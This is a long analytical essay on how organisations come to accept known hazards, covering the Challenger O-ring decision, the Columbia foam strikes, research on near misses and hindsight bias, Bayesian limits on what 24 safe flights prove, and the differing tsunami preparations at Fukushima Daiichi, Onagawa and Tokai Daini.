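The 1984 decision relied on a calculation and a laboratory test. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and in the test a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed. That left a margin of about 5%. A limit based on how much damage a ring could take and still seal had replaced the original expectation of no erosion.

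In April 1985 a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal and eroded by 0.171 inches, and only the secondary O-ring held the gas back. The erosion was nearly twice the maximum given by Thiokol's calculation, which assumed that the primary would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, asked why this had not cast doubt on the similar calculation for the field joints. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, replied that putty had probably hidden a defective ring during the leak test before launch. Testing at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 100 would blow through the putty and reveal such a ring, and the field joints were already tested at the higher pressure.

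But the stronger test also blew holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the O-rings. After Thiokol raised the test pressure for nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it was 88%. A safety check that damages the seal's protection is the sort of interaction Perrow had in mind, but Thiokol and NASA understood this one before the accident. They chose the higher pressure anyway to be sure that each ring could seal.

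### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the joints had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol had since tested how well an O-ring followed metal surfaces as they moved apart. At 100°F the O-ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. They expected the secondary O-ring in a real joint to be dependable only for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

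Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, asked his colleagues to make sure that engineers, not programme managers, decided the launch temperature. In a first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol said it thought NASA should delay. Two Marshall managers on that call later gave the Rogers Commission different accounts of it. Judson Lovingood said he had heard a recommendation to delay and had suggested informing Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, said he had heard only questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

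The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. It lasted three hours, according to a teaching sheet from the University of Waterloo. Thiokol faxed its charts and recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had worked on the seals, explained that if gas got past the primary seal, the secondary seal might not hold. Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer. Their managers came back in favour of launching, although the engineers still objected. At launch the next morning, the joint temperature was 31°F.

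*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that managers told the engineers they would need evidence for their concern. The engineers had too few tests below 53°F to establish whether the O-rings would work, and the managers did not accept this lack of data as a reason to wait.

But under Marshall's own rule on launch constraints, a problem this serious was supposed to hold up flights until someone had solved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur. A lack of data about cold O-rings was therefore a reason not to launch.

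### What the temperature data showed

The participants looked at the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, but did not use the data from flights without damage, which would have shown a different pattern. Field joints had been damaged on seven flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Four of these were cold and three were warm, so from the damaged flights alone, damage seemed to occur at any temperature.

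| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

All four cold flights had damage, compared with three of the 19 warm ones. (The Rogers Commission's figure of three of 20 includes a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.) There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from the 23, and 35 ways to choose four from the seven damaged ones, so if temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all have damage is about 1 in 250. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the results.

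The leak test alone does not seem to explain the damage on the four cold flights. All four came after Thiokol raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 pounds, but 11 warm flights also had the stronger test, and only two of them had field-joint damage. Among these 15 flights, the chance of damage being so concentrated in the cold ones would be only about 1 in 90 if temperature made no difference.

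If nozzle joints are counted along with field joints, 14 of the 23 flights had some O-ring damage, and ten of those 14 were warm. If temperature had no effect, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the 14 is about one in nine, which is too high to have persuaded a sceptic that cold mattered. The engineers needed to separate the field joints from the nozzle joints and include the undamaged flights, but nobody did both. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA as resisting probabilistic risk analysis altogether, and quotes a former head of reliability there as saying that statistics "don't count for anything".

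In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a model to data from the earlier flights. They estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure in a field joint, and that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced that chance to about 2%. The 13% estimate extends the trend to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, so it could be badly wrong.

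If it was roughly right, Challenger would probably have survived the launch. NASA would then have had a safe flight at 31°F, and the engineers who had objected would have found it harder to object to the next cold-weather launch.

### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, explains the whole series of decisions, not only the last one. She argued that each decision looked reasonable to the people making it, given what they had already accepted.

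Under production pressure, flying was the default, and anyone who wanted a delay had to justify it. Two NASA officials told the Rogers Commission that the agency approved the 1983 waiver to let a flight go ahead the following week, though Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied the connection. Thiokol set up a task force on the seals in August 1985. By October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, was complaining that other departments were delaying it "by every possible means".

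Every flight that returned with scorched O-rings gave false assurance that scorched O-rings were safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is no guide to the next. His comparison slightly understates the value of safe flights, since each is weak evidence of safety and 24 of them rule out a very high risk of disaster. But if every launch had a 3% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would still succeed almost half the time (0.97 to the 24th power is 0.48).

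Vaughan called the third element structural secrecy. Information gets lost in a large organisation because people divide up the work, see different documents and rely on summaries, even if nobody means to hide anything. NASA's flight reviews had four levels, from the contractor through Marshall and Houston to headquarters. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol and Marshall prepared an 18-page analysis that mentioned low temperature. It was cut to a single chart by the time it reached the top level, and the mention of temperature was gone. Officials at the two highest levels never learned of the launch constraint or its six waivers. By January 1986 Marshall's tracking system wrongly listed the problem as closed, so Challenger flew without a recorded waiver.

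Structural secrecy did not hide the O-ring problem from everyone at headquarters. Weeks had signed the 1983 waiver, and in June 1985 he received a memo about the nozzle O-ring failure. Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in August 1985, and the Rogers Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require repairs before the next flight. But the briefing also gave a reassuring interpretation of the facts, stating that it was safe to fly as long as the joints passed the stronger leak test.

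In the amoral calculator model, managers understood the danger and launched because delay would cost more than the expected loss. Some of the evidence fits this model. Thiokol depended on NASA for the contract, and in December 1985 one of its engineers, Brian Russell, gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, which no one had yet fixed. He told the Rogers Commission that he did this "because I was asked to do it."

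The model explains the launch itself poorly. A manager who believed in anything like a 13% chance of losing a crew and a shuttle would have waited a day for warmer weather on grounds of cost alone. A calculation could have favoured launching only if managers thought the risk was tiny. They evidently did, which leaves the question of why. Weeks testified that the boosters were among the least worrying parts of the programme. The Rogers Commission found the same confidence in letters written before the accident, so the evidence doesn't rest only on what a manager would be expected to say afterwards.

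The Commission's own verdict was less clear about whether managers had accepted a danger they understood or had failed to understand it. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, summarises the verdict as saying that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous.

The engineers who objected are harder for Vaughan's account to explain. If the organisation had come to see erosion as normal, it is unclear why Ray, Boisjoly and Ebeling did not. Part of the explanation is that the objections on 27 January were narrower than people often remember. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying "under normal circumstances", meaning within past experience. Russell had asked to close the problem in December, yet Ebeling remembered him as one of the engineers who were adamant about the cold seven weeks later. They had accepted erosion along with everyone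 else, and they objected because 31°F was outside the range in which they had accepted it.

But normalisation describes the organisation's official position better than it describes everyone's beliefs. Ray had rejected the joint before the shuttle flew. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering that a failure in a field joint could cost lives, and by December Ebeling thought that Thiokol should ship no more motors. Ebeling told the Rogers Commission that he had not said so "to the right people". Some of the people who worked most closely with the joint still saw the danger, but they had no authority to stop a flight.

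### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, but Boisjoly argued in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that the agency and its contractor had not rethought how they judged risk. If he was right, we would expect NASA to treat some other fault the same way.

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break up when it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

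Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. As Sedlar and colleagues describe, NASA first classed the loss of foam as an in-flight anomaly, a category for unexpected problems. Only months before the accident, NASA downgraded it to an "action item" because it had happened so often without serious harm, although nobody had solved the problem. According to the official findings, reprinted in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, NASA did not fully understand why foam came off on almost all flights.

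The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that people throughout NASA had tolerated the foam "without sufficient engineering justification". It held that NASA had come to accept foam anomalies as routine in the same way as O-ring anomalies. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's judgement that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The organisational causes the board listed included years of tight resources, schedule pressure and the habit of treating the shuttle as operational when it was still experimental.

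Vaughan testified to the board and then helped to write its report, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation. The facts about the foam are better evidence. A rubber seal in a booster and insulation on a fuel tank have little in common physically, and different specialists were responsible for them. Yet NASA classified the damage in similar ways, as one would expect if the organisation was the cause.

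Comparing the two accidents does not show that culture, rather than money, was the cause. Before both, NASA was under cost and schedule pressure and was flying the same basic design, and any of these might have led to similar decisions. NASA also accepted many other anomalies over more than 100 flights, and a fair test would have to count how many of them engineers had been right to accept.

Dillon and colleagues (2013), whose work Sedlar and colleagues describe, looked beyond the two fatal faults and charted the anomalies reported on shuttle missions before and after each accident. Reports were frequent on early missions and fell as successful flights accumulated, until an accident occurred. The researchers thought the decline came from people no longer reporting familiar problems, rather than from engineers fixing them. The decline alone cannot show which explanation is right, because either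 would reduce the number of reports. Experiments on how people interpret near misses can test the psychological part of the researchers' explanation more directly.

### The same idea in other industries

Writers have since applied the idea of the normalisation of deviance to refineries, hospitals and railways, and more recently to AI laboratories. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers and kept 33 about safety in high-risk industries, leaving out those that discussed only the shuttle accidents. Fourteen of the 33 concerned healthcare. One described clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors before the anaesthetic has fully worn off, to free the operating theatre sooner. Another of the 33 found that train drivers had come to interpret signals in ways that let them go faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal.

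The review sorted the explanations in these papers into seven themes:

- people growing used to a risk
- production pressure
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- the absence of bad consequences
- weak responses to early warnings

Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Only three of the 14 discussed people growing used to risk, compared with eight of nine papers on the energy and process industries.

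These counts measure what the papers discuss, not how often each factor causes accidents. Twenty-one of the 33 papers relied on secondary data, and many were conceptual articles or studies of a single accident. Only one researcher coded the texts, and the team did not use a standard tool to assess the papers' quality. Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and untested.

A larger review of the same kind would not help much. Like the accident investigations Perrow criticised, these studies seldom cover places where people departed from a rule for years without harm, perhaps because the rule was needlessly strict. According to one reviewed paper on the oil and gas industry, shortcuts rarely lead to serious safety problems. Without knowing how often normalised departures are harmless, nobody can say how much one raises the chance of an accident.

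The examples also extend Vaughan's idea to a different kind of behaviour. A nurse who skips a barcode scan because the scanner is broken is breaking a rule to get through a shift, whereas NASA's managers mostly changed the rule, in formal meetings, with calculations and signatures. A supervisor might stop the nurse by enforcing the written procedure. NASA's written procedure included the waivers, so stricter compliance would have done little unless someone had also questioned the grounds for granting them.

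## Experiments on near misses and hindsight

Reports of shuttle anomalies fell as successful flights accumulated, possibly because people had stopped treating familiar problems as warnings. Robin Dillon, who helped document that decline, had already tested the idea in experiments with Catherine Tinsley, a colleague at Georgetown University.

### Rating a lucky manager

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and avoided failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed. The pattern held for both NASA participants and students.

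The lucky manager was rated higher than the one who failed, which is odd because only luck separated them. Someone who judges only the managers' decisions should rate them equally, and someone who thinks a manager should answer for letting a mission get into trouble should mark both down. Neither view justifies treating the lucky escape as a success.

Psychologists call this outcome bias, and other teams have found it in medical decisions. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described it in 1988, starting with an experiment on 20 people. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated that experiment with 692 people recruited online. Each person read about a man with a heart condition who had a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients, then rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3. When a physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81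 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Even participants who said outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after a success.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a version of the same story. The average rating was 1.66 when the patient survived and 0.88 when the patient died, and a later round of questions gave similar results. The death rate was apparently 8% in the story that ended well and 2% in the other. If so, participants rated the riskier decision higher because it had succeeded.

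These studies did not test near misses, so they support only part of Dillon and Tinsley's result. They show that people judge a decision by its outcome, but not that people count a near miss as a good outcome.

### When a near miss alarms people

Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near misses affect what people do. Participants planned the daily operations of a simulated rover, using data on failures and estimates of damage to its wheels. According to the online supplement, only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option because they felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

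The same researchers found a similar effect with hurricanes. People who knew that a house had escaped an earlier storm by chance were less willing to buy flood insurance. The same was true of participants with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters.

But some near misses make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and about oil rigs in the path of a storm. They limited "near miss" to good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes last-minute heroic rescues. People took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen (a "resilient" near miss), and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss). According to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, information about the harm an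 event almost caused makes people more likely to see it as a vulnerable near miss.

Suppose a tree falls in a storm and misses a house. Someone could accurately tell the owner that "the house survived the storm" or that "the tree landed a metre from the bedroom", but the choice is likely to affect whether the owner has the other trees cut back. An engineer reporting a scorched seal can similarly write that the joint held or state how much of the seal was left.

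*Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an American association of workplace-health specialists, calls the research on near misses "unequivocal". That is too strong, because the leading researchers it names are Dillon, Tinsley and their co-author Matthew Cronin, a small group whose studies use similar written scenarios and so can't independently confirm one another. Effects found in psychology often shrink when other teams repeat the experiments.

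*On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* provides some independent evidence that narrow escapes can feel good. In one experiment with 51 people and another with 104, participants watched a wheel of fortune. They felt luckier when it stopped close to a major penalty and less lucky when it stopped close to a jackpot, although they won and lost nothing in either case. This is weaker evidence about complacency, because people who say they were lucky have at least noticed the role of luck. Also, unlike a scorched seal, which may reveal a good deal about the risk on the next flight, a near loss on a fair wheel doesn't help predict the next spin.

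### What 24 safe flights prove

People have some reason to feel safer after a run of successes. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were simply updating their beliefs on the evidence, as Bayes's rule requires. Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and one can calculate how much evidence of safety that record provided.

Suppose every flight has the same unknown chance, p, of ending in disaster, and that the result of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of one safe flight is 1 − p, so the chance of 24 in a row is (1 − p)^24. Suppose also that before the first flight every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes's rule then gives more weight to the values that made 24 safe flights likely. The weighted average of p works out as

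(losses + 1) / (flights + 2) = (0 + 1) / (24 + 2) = 1/26, or about 3.8%.

This is the expected failure rate, but anyone deciding whether to fly also needs to know how bad the true rate could be. One way to set a limit is to find the value of p at which 24 safe flights would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117, or about 12%.

At the usual 95% standard, 24 safe shuttle flights in a row could not rule out a one-in-nine chance of disaster on each flight. (Using a uniform prior gives nearly the same upper limit, 11.3%.) Ruling out a one-in-100 chance would have taken 299 safe flights in a row, or roughly 60 years at the shuttle's early pace of 24 flights in about five years.

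The estimate of 1 in 26 depends heavily on the starting point. A uniform prior implies an expected failure rate of 1 in 2 before the first launch, which no engineer believed. Someone who began with an estimate of 1 in 100, held as firmly as if they had already seen 98 safe flights, would end with 1 in 124. Almost all of that person's confidence would come from the original estimate rather than from the 24 flights.

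Both calculations also assume that the flights were alike. Challenger's last launch took place in colder weather than any earlier one, so the record of earlier flights was a poor guide to its risk. The assumption that p stays constant also fails if success changes how people behave. When managers accept slightly more damage after each safe flight, the risk rises while the growing record of safe flights makes it seem low.

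Counting each flight only as safe or lost also discards what near misses reveal. Imagine two rockets that have each flown 24 times without a loss. Each has a joint with two seals, and disaster follows only if both fail. On one rocket the first seal has never failed, so nobody has learned how well the second works. On the other, the first seal has failed six times and the second has held every time. The same formula can be applied to each seal in turn:

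| Record over 24 flights | First seal fails | Second seal then fails | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No near misses | 1/26 | 1/2 | 1.9% |
| Six near misses | 7/26 | 1/8 | 3.4% |

On these figures, the rocket with six near misses is nearly twice as risky, although its record of outcomes looks just as good. The second seal has passed six tests, which is reassuring, but the discovery that it is needed on about a quarter of flights matters more.

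A person who knew nothing about either rocket would start from an estimate of 25% (1/2 × 1/2), so even the record with six near misses should make that person more confident. Some extra confidence may therefore have been reasonable in the experiments, because participants who read about near misses also learned that no disaster had followed. The better evidence of a mistake is that participants took more risk without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely.

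### Hindsight

A clean record makes a hazard look smaller than it may be, and an accident makes it look larger. In experiments on this effect published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an unfamiliar historical event, such as a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He did not tell one group the ending, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

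Whichever ending people had heard, they rated it as more likely than did people who had heard none. Hearing an ending also changed which facts in the account they thought mattered. Groups with the same facts found different endings likely, so the account could not have pointed clearly to all of them. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated its likelihood.

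After a disaster, the hindsight effect that Fischhoff studied makes the event seem more likely than it did beforehand, and outcome bias makes the decisions that led to it seem worse. A reader of the files therefore tends to think that the danger was plain and that the manager who accepted it was careless. Courts face this problem when they decide whether a disaster was foreseeable, as Japanese courts did after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

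Hindsight affects some kinds of evidence less than others. Knowing about an accident may change how alarming a memo seems, but it doesn't change the memo's date or the temperature written in it.

### The warnings that came to nothing

Even an investigator with no hindsight bias would have a lopsided collection of warnings because, as Perrow pointed out, inquiries cover only the systems that failed. The following figures are invented to show how much this can matter. They describe 100 similar plants over ten years:

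| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on file | 5 | 57 | 62 |
| No warning on file | 0 | 38 | 38 |

Of the 62 plants with warnings, only five (8%) had accidents. Inquiries would examine only the plants that had accidents, find a warning at all five and conclude that managers had ignored clear signs. Managers would have had to act on about 12 warnings for each accident they prevented. That is easy to justify if acting means replacing a gauge, but much harder if it means closing the plant for a year.

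A fair sample would have to use warnings as they were written at the time and include organisations that never had an accident. Readers who did not know the outcomes would judge how specific and serious each warning was. Researchers would also have to find out why some warnings were not followed by accidents. Some were wrong, some described real dangers that did no harm only by luck, and some led to repairs. If researchers counted repaired faults as false alarms, warnings would seem least reliable in the organisations that paid most attention to them.

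Aviation has some of the necessary records. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of incidents, quoted in a Georgetown University account of research on airlines, includes events that "could have affected the safety of operation". This covers far more than crashes, but an event is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it.

The best records for preventing accidents may also differ from the best ones for research. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), a memorandum from an American research organisation, recommends prioritising near misses with the most severe potential outcomes. This is sensible for a safety office with limited staff, but a researcher who used its files to estimate how often near misses lead to disaster would get a misleading answer unless they corrected for the events the office had left out.

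### From individuals to organisations

Tinsley has since written that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame when organisations fail to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute. If these factors are basic, nearly everyone shares them, so they cannot explain on their own why one organisation acts on a warning and another does not.

Leadership seems to account for some of the difference. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised the project's importance and gave safety more weight relative to goals such as efficiency. Leaders may have talked more about safety when engineers were already looking harder for problems, so the records alone cannot establish the cause. But in experiments, brief messages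 about accountability and a project's significance made NASA managers and business students examine near misses more critically.

Whether people feel able to speak up also matters. In *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them*, Gaskell describes healthcare research led by Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School, which suggests that close calls can lead to improvements when staff are comfortable talking about them. Kroll and colleagues list a culture of "no bad news" among the recurring factors in disasters. They also warn that people may treat the steps of risk management as ends in themselves, without reducing any risk.

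A modest bias in how managers are judged can increase the risk a whole company takes, because it affects who is promoted. Suppose cautious managers have a 1% chance of failure on each project and bold managers have a 5% chance. After five projects, 95% of the cautious managers and 77% of the bold ones will have clean records (0.99 and 0.95, each to the fifth power). If the bold managers also finish sooner and spend less, most of them will look like the better candidates. Senior posts will then tend to go to people who take more risk if those deciding promotions rate lucky managers as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did. This can happen even when every manager understands the hazards on their own projects.

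The experiments leave out much of what happened at NASA. Each participant decides alone, with no lives at stake, from a short description in which the researchers have already picked out the relevant facts. An average rating also cannot represent a dispute like the one on the night before Challenger's launch, when alarmed engineers disagreed with the managers who had authority over the decision.

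People can misjudge a near miss only if they have heard of it. The operators at Three Mile Island did not misjudge the one at Davis-Besse, because nobody had told them about it.

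## Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa: one tsunami, two operators

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into nuclear plants along the coast. At Fukushima Daiichi, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), three reactors melted down. Onagawa, a Tohoku Electric plant farther north, shut down with its fuel intact. TEPCO's engineers had calculated almost three years earlier that a wave of 15.7 metres could reach their site. Unlike the warning at Three Mile Island, which never reached the control room, theirs had reached a senior executive with the power to act on it.

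The two plants had similar reactors and faced the same tsunami under different operators. But they are an imperfect natural experiment, because in 2008 Tohoku Electric sided with TEPCO in the argument about how large a tsunami to expect.

### Where the water went

The fullest account of what TEPCO knew is the Tokyo High Court's June 2025 judgment in a shareholders' lawsuit, available on the Courts of Japan website. It gives heights at Fukushima Daiichi from a base level at the nearby port of Onahama. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres, those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres, and the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the reactors at only 4 metres. TEPCO's design tsunami, the wave it planned for, was 5.5 or 5.7 metres, depending on the document. The 2011 tsunami flooded the whole area around the main buildings, including the ground at 13 metres.

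Units 1 to 4 had all their alternating-current equipment, and most of their direct-current equipment, on the ground floors or in the basements. The doors and air intakes could not keep water out. The High Court found that a wave about one metre above the 10-metre ground could knock out all this equipment, whether or not the external power lines survived. Flooding disabled the backups together, and anyone could have predicted this from a floor plan. The accident therefore differs from Perrow's normal accidents, which come from surprising combinations of small faults.

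The plant stood on low ground partly by choice. According to the American Nuclear Society, TEPCO had permission to excavate the site to a height that made it easier to bring in equipment and supplies by sea. A mission from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, concluded in 2011 that the plant had too few layers of defence against tsunamis.

### What TEPCO knew

In July 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published an assessment of the deep-sea trench that runs along this coast. It listed three earthquakes in 400 years that had caused unusually large tsunamis (in 1611, 1677 and 1896). None had occurred off Fukushima, but the assessment treated the whole trench as a single zone where another could occur anywhere. That rate implies about a 20% chance of at least one in the next 30 years (1 − e^(−3 × 30/400) = 0.20). The published figure for any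 particular stretch of about 200 kilometres was 6%.

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers had issued a standard method for calculating tsunami heights five months earlier. The method included no such earthquake off Fukushima, so an operator that followed it could ignore the possibility. In the society's 2004 survey of specialists, the seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that these earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that they could not happen off Fukushima.

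TEPCO had to choose because in September 2006 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, told operators to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines and report back. An affiliated company used the civil engineers' method to model the 1896 earthquake at the part of the trench that was worst for Fukushima Daiichi.

| Part of the site | Ground level | Calculated wave | Depth of water |
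|---|---|---|---|
| North side | 13 m | 13.7 m | 0.7 m |
| In front of Units 5 and 6 | 4 m | 10.2 m | 6.2 m |
| In front of Units 1 to 4 | 4 m | 9.3 m | 5.3 m |
| South side | 10 m | 15.7 m | 5.7 m |

On 10 June 2008 TEPCO's civil engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining this to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. They told him that keeping the water out would take a wall about 10 metres high on the 10-metre ground, or a wall of about 3 metres behind a new offshore breakwater. The engineer who led the briefing admitted that the 2002 assessment gave no clear grounds for its view, but argued that seismologists could not rule it out and that the experts who would review the plant for the regulator wanted it included. In their slides the engineers also noted that consulting outside experts was a risk because TEPCO would be showing them its current results.

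By early August Muto had decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and to make construction depend on the answer. TEPCO told other utilities in a paper that it could not refute the assessment, but that accepting it would require defences it could not build quickly. The plan was therefore for the society to revise its method in about three years, and for TEPCO to use the old method in its report to the regulator in the meantime. TEPCO also proposed doing whatever protective work was feasible before the revision.

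Asking for more study is a reasonable response to a real scientific dispute and also a convenient way to postpone an expensive decision. A company's actions while it waits are some evidence of whether it wanted to resolve the dispute or delay the decision. The High Court found that when the tsunami came, Fukushima Daiichi had no protection against a wave higher than 10 metres.

Others besides Muto heard the warning. At a meeting that TEPCO's most senior executives attended in February 2009, a manager mentioned that some people thought a wave of about 14 metres could come. Nobody asked who these people were or why they thought so.

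The tsunami that followed the Jogan earthquake of 869 was another piece of evidence, but the courts have been even less willing to find that anyone should have acted on it. In January 2024, the Tokyo High Court ruled in a claim against the government that a wave above site level from an earthquake of that size had not been foreseeable, according to the Ministry of Justice's case summary, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*. The ruling became final in January 2026, according to a list from Japan's science ministry, *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (MEXT, 2026).

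### The regulator

Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the accident concluded that TEPCO and the regulator had both known since at least 2006 that a major tsunami could cut all power at Fukushima Daiichi, and had put off safety measures, according to Star Tribune's *Key findings* (2012). The likelihood of such a tsunami was disputed, however, and TEPCO did not give the regulator its most alarming estimate, the 15.7-metre result, until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

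The regulator could have pressed TEPCO harder. In mid-2008 the company's final report on the earthquake check for Fukushima Daiichi was due by June 2009. By February 2009 TEPCO expected to finish the check of Unit 3 in August 2011 and of Unit 2 in November 2012. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inquiry described the relationship between the regulator and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. The inquiry's summary, excerpted in beSpacific's *Report*, called the accident "manmade" and blamed organisational and regulatory systems rather than the competence of any individual.

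### What Onagawa shows

At the February 2009 meeting, Ichiro Takekuro, the head of TEPCO's nuclear division, asked about the situation at other plants. An engineer replied that Onagawa had been on high ground from the start. People often credit this to one Tohoku Electric engineer who insisted on the height when the company planned the plant. If that is right, he still needed colleagues who would listen and a company that would pay, so the organisation of that time deserves some credit too, but the episode is weak evidence of how Tohoku Electric handled warnings decades later.

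In 2008, Tohoku Electric thought it need not treat the 2002 assessment as a firm basis for design, and planned to ask experts about this view. When TEPCO presented its plan for further study, Tohoku Electric's representative agreed with it. The two companies responded to the warning in much the same way, but Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was already on a high site.

The tsunami also differed between the two plants. TEPCO's calculated tsunami heights for a single site ranged from 9.3 to 15.7 metres, so two bays on different parts of the coast could easily receive very different waves from one earthquake. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre, which was about 130 kilometres off its peninsula and 178 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, so distance does not explain why it escaped. Subsidence would not have helped it either, because sinking ground leaves a plant lower when the wave arrives. Surviving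 power lines are useful to a plant with dry switchgear, but on the High Court's findings they would not have saved Units 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi.

The height of the sites, then, was probably the main difference. A high site protects against a large wave from any source, including an earthquake that nobody thought to include in a calculation. But the companies chose the sites when they planned the plants in the 1960s and 1970s, so the choice is evidence about that period, while the puzzle about known hazards concerns 2008.

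Tokai Daini, a plant south of Fukushima, is a better comparison for that year. Its owner, Japan Atomic Power, was considering the same assessment at the same time, and on 5 August 2008 its executives agreed to study defences based on it. The worst calculated wave was 12.24 metres above the local port's base level, which would have flooded the site. The company was already planning to build a bank from other projects' waste soil, with its top more than 10 metres above the same base level. It finished the bank in May 2009, and by September it had added waterproof doors, shutters and low barriers. The High Court noted that the company had not worked out detailed design conditions for this work, which did not make the buildings watertight.

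Someone at Japan Atomic Power asked whether it was all right to delay as TEPCO proposed. The company supported TEPCO's plan anyway and left the assessment out of its own report to the regulator, while quietly building partial defences against a hazard it did not officially recognise.

This comparison is fair evidence for the organisational explanation, because two companies with the same information acted differently. But it fits about equally well with the idea that decision-makers accept risks when the remedy is expensive. Japan Atomic Power could use soil it already needed to dispose of, while TEPCO faced building a ten-metre wall or a new breakwater. Since the company with the cheaper remedy was the one that acted, two companies are too few to separate the effect of culture from that of cost. The comparison does show that operators could act despite the uncertain science.

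### The case that the hazard was not established

TEPCO's former executives have a better defence than the 15.7-metre figure suggests. In 2003 the government headquarters graded its own assessment, giving an A for the size of the expected earthquake but a C, "rather low", for both the zone and the probability. C was the lowest zone grade among the 18 earthquakes it assessed. The Cabinet Office had wanted to stop publication, but settled for a warning in the preface about the limits of the data. Neither a national disaster-planning body nor the prefectures of Fukushima and Ibaraki included a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima in their plans.

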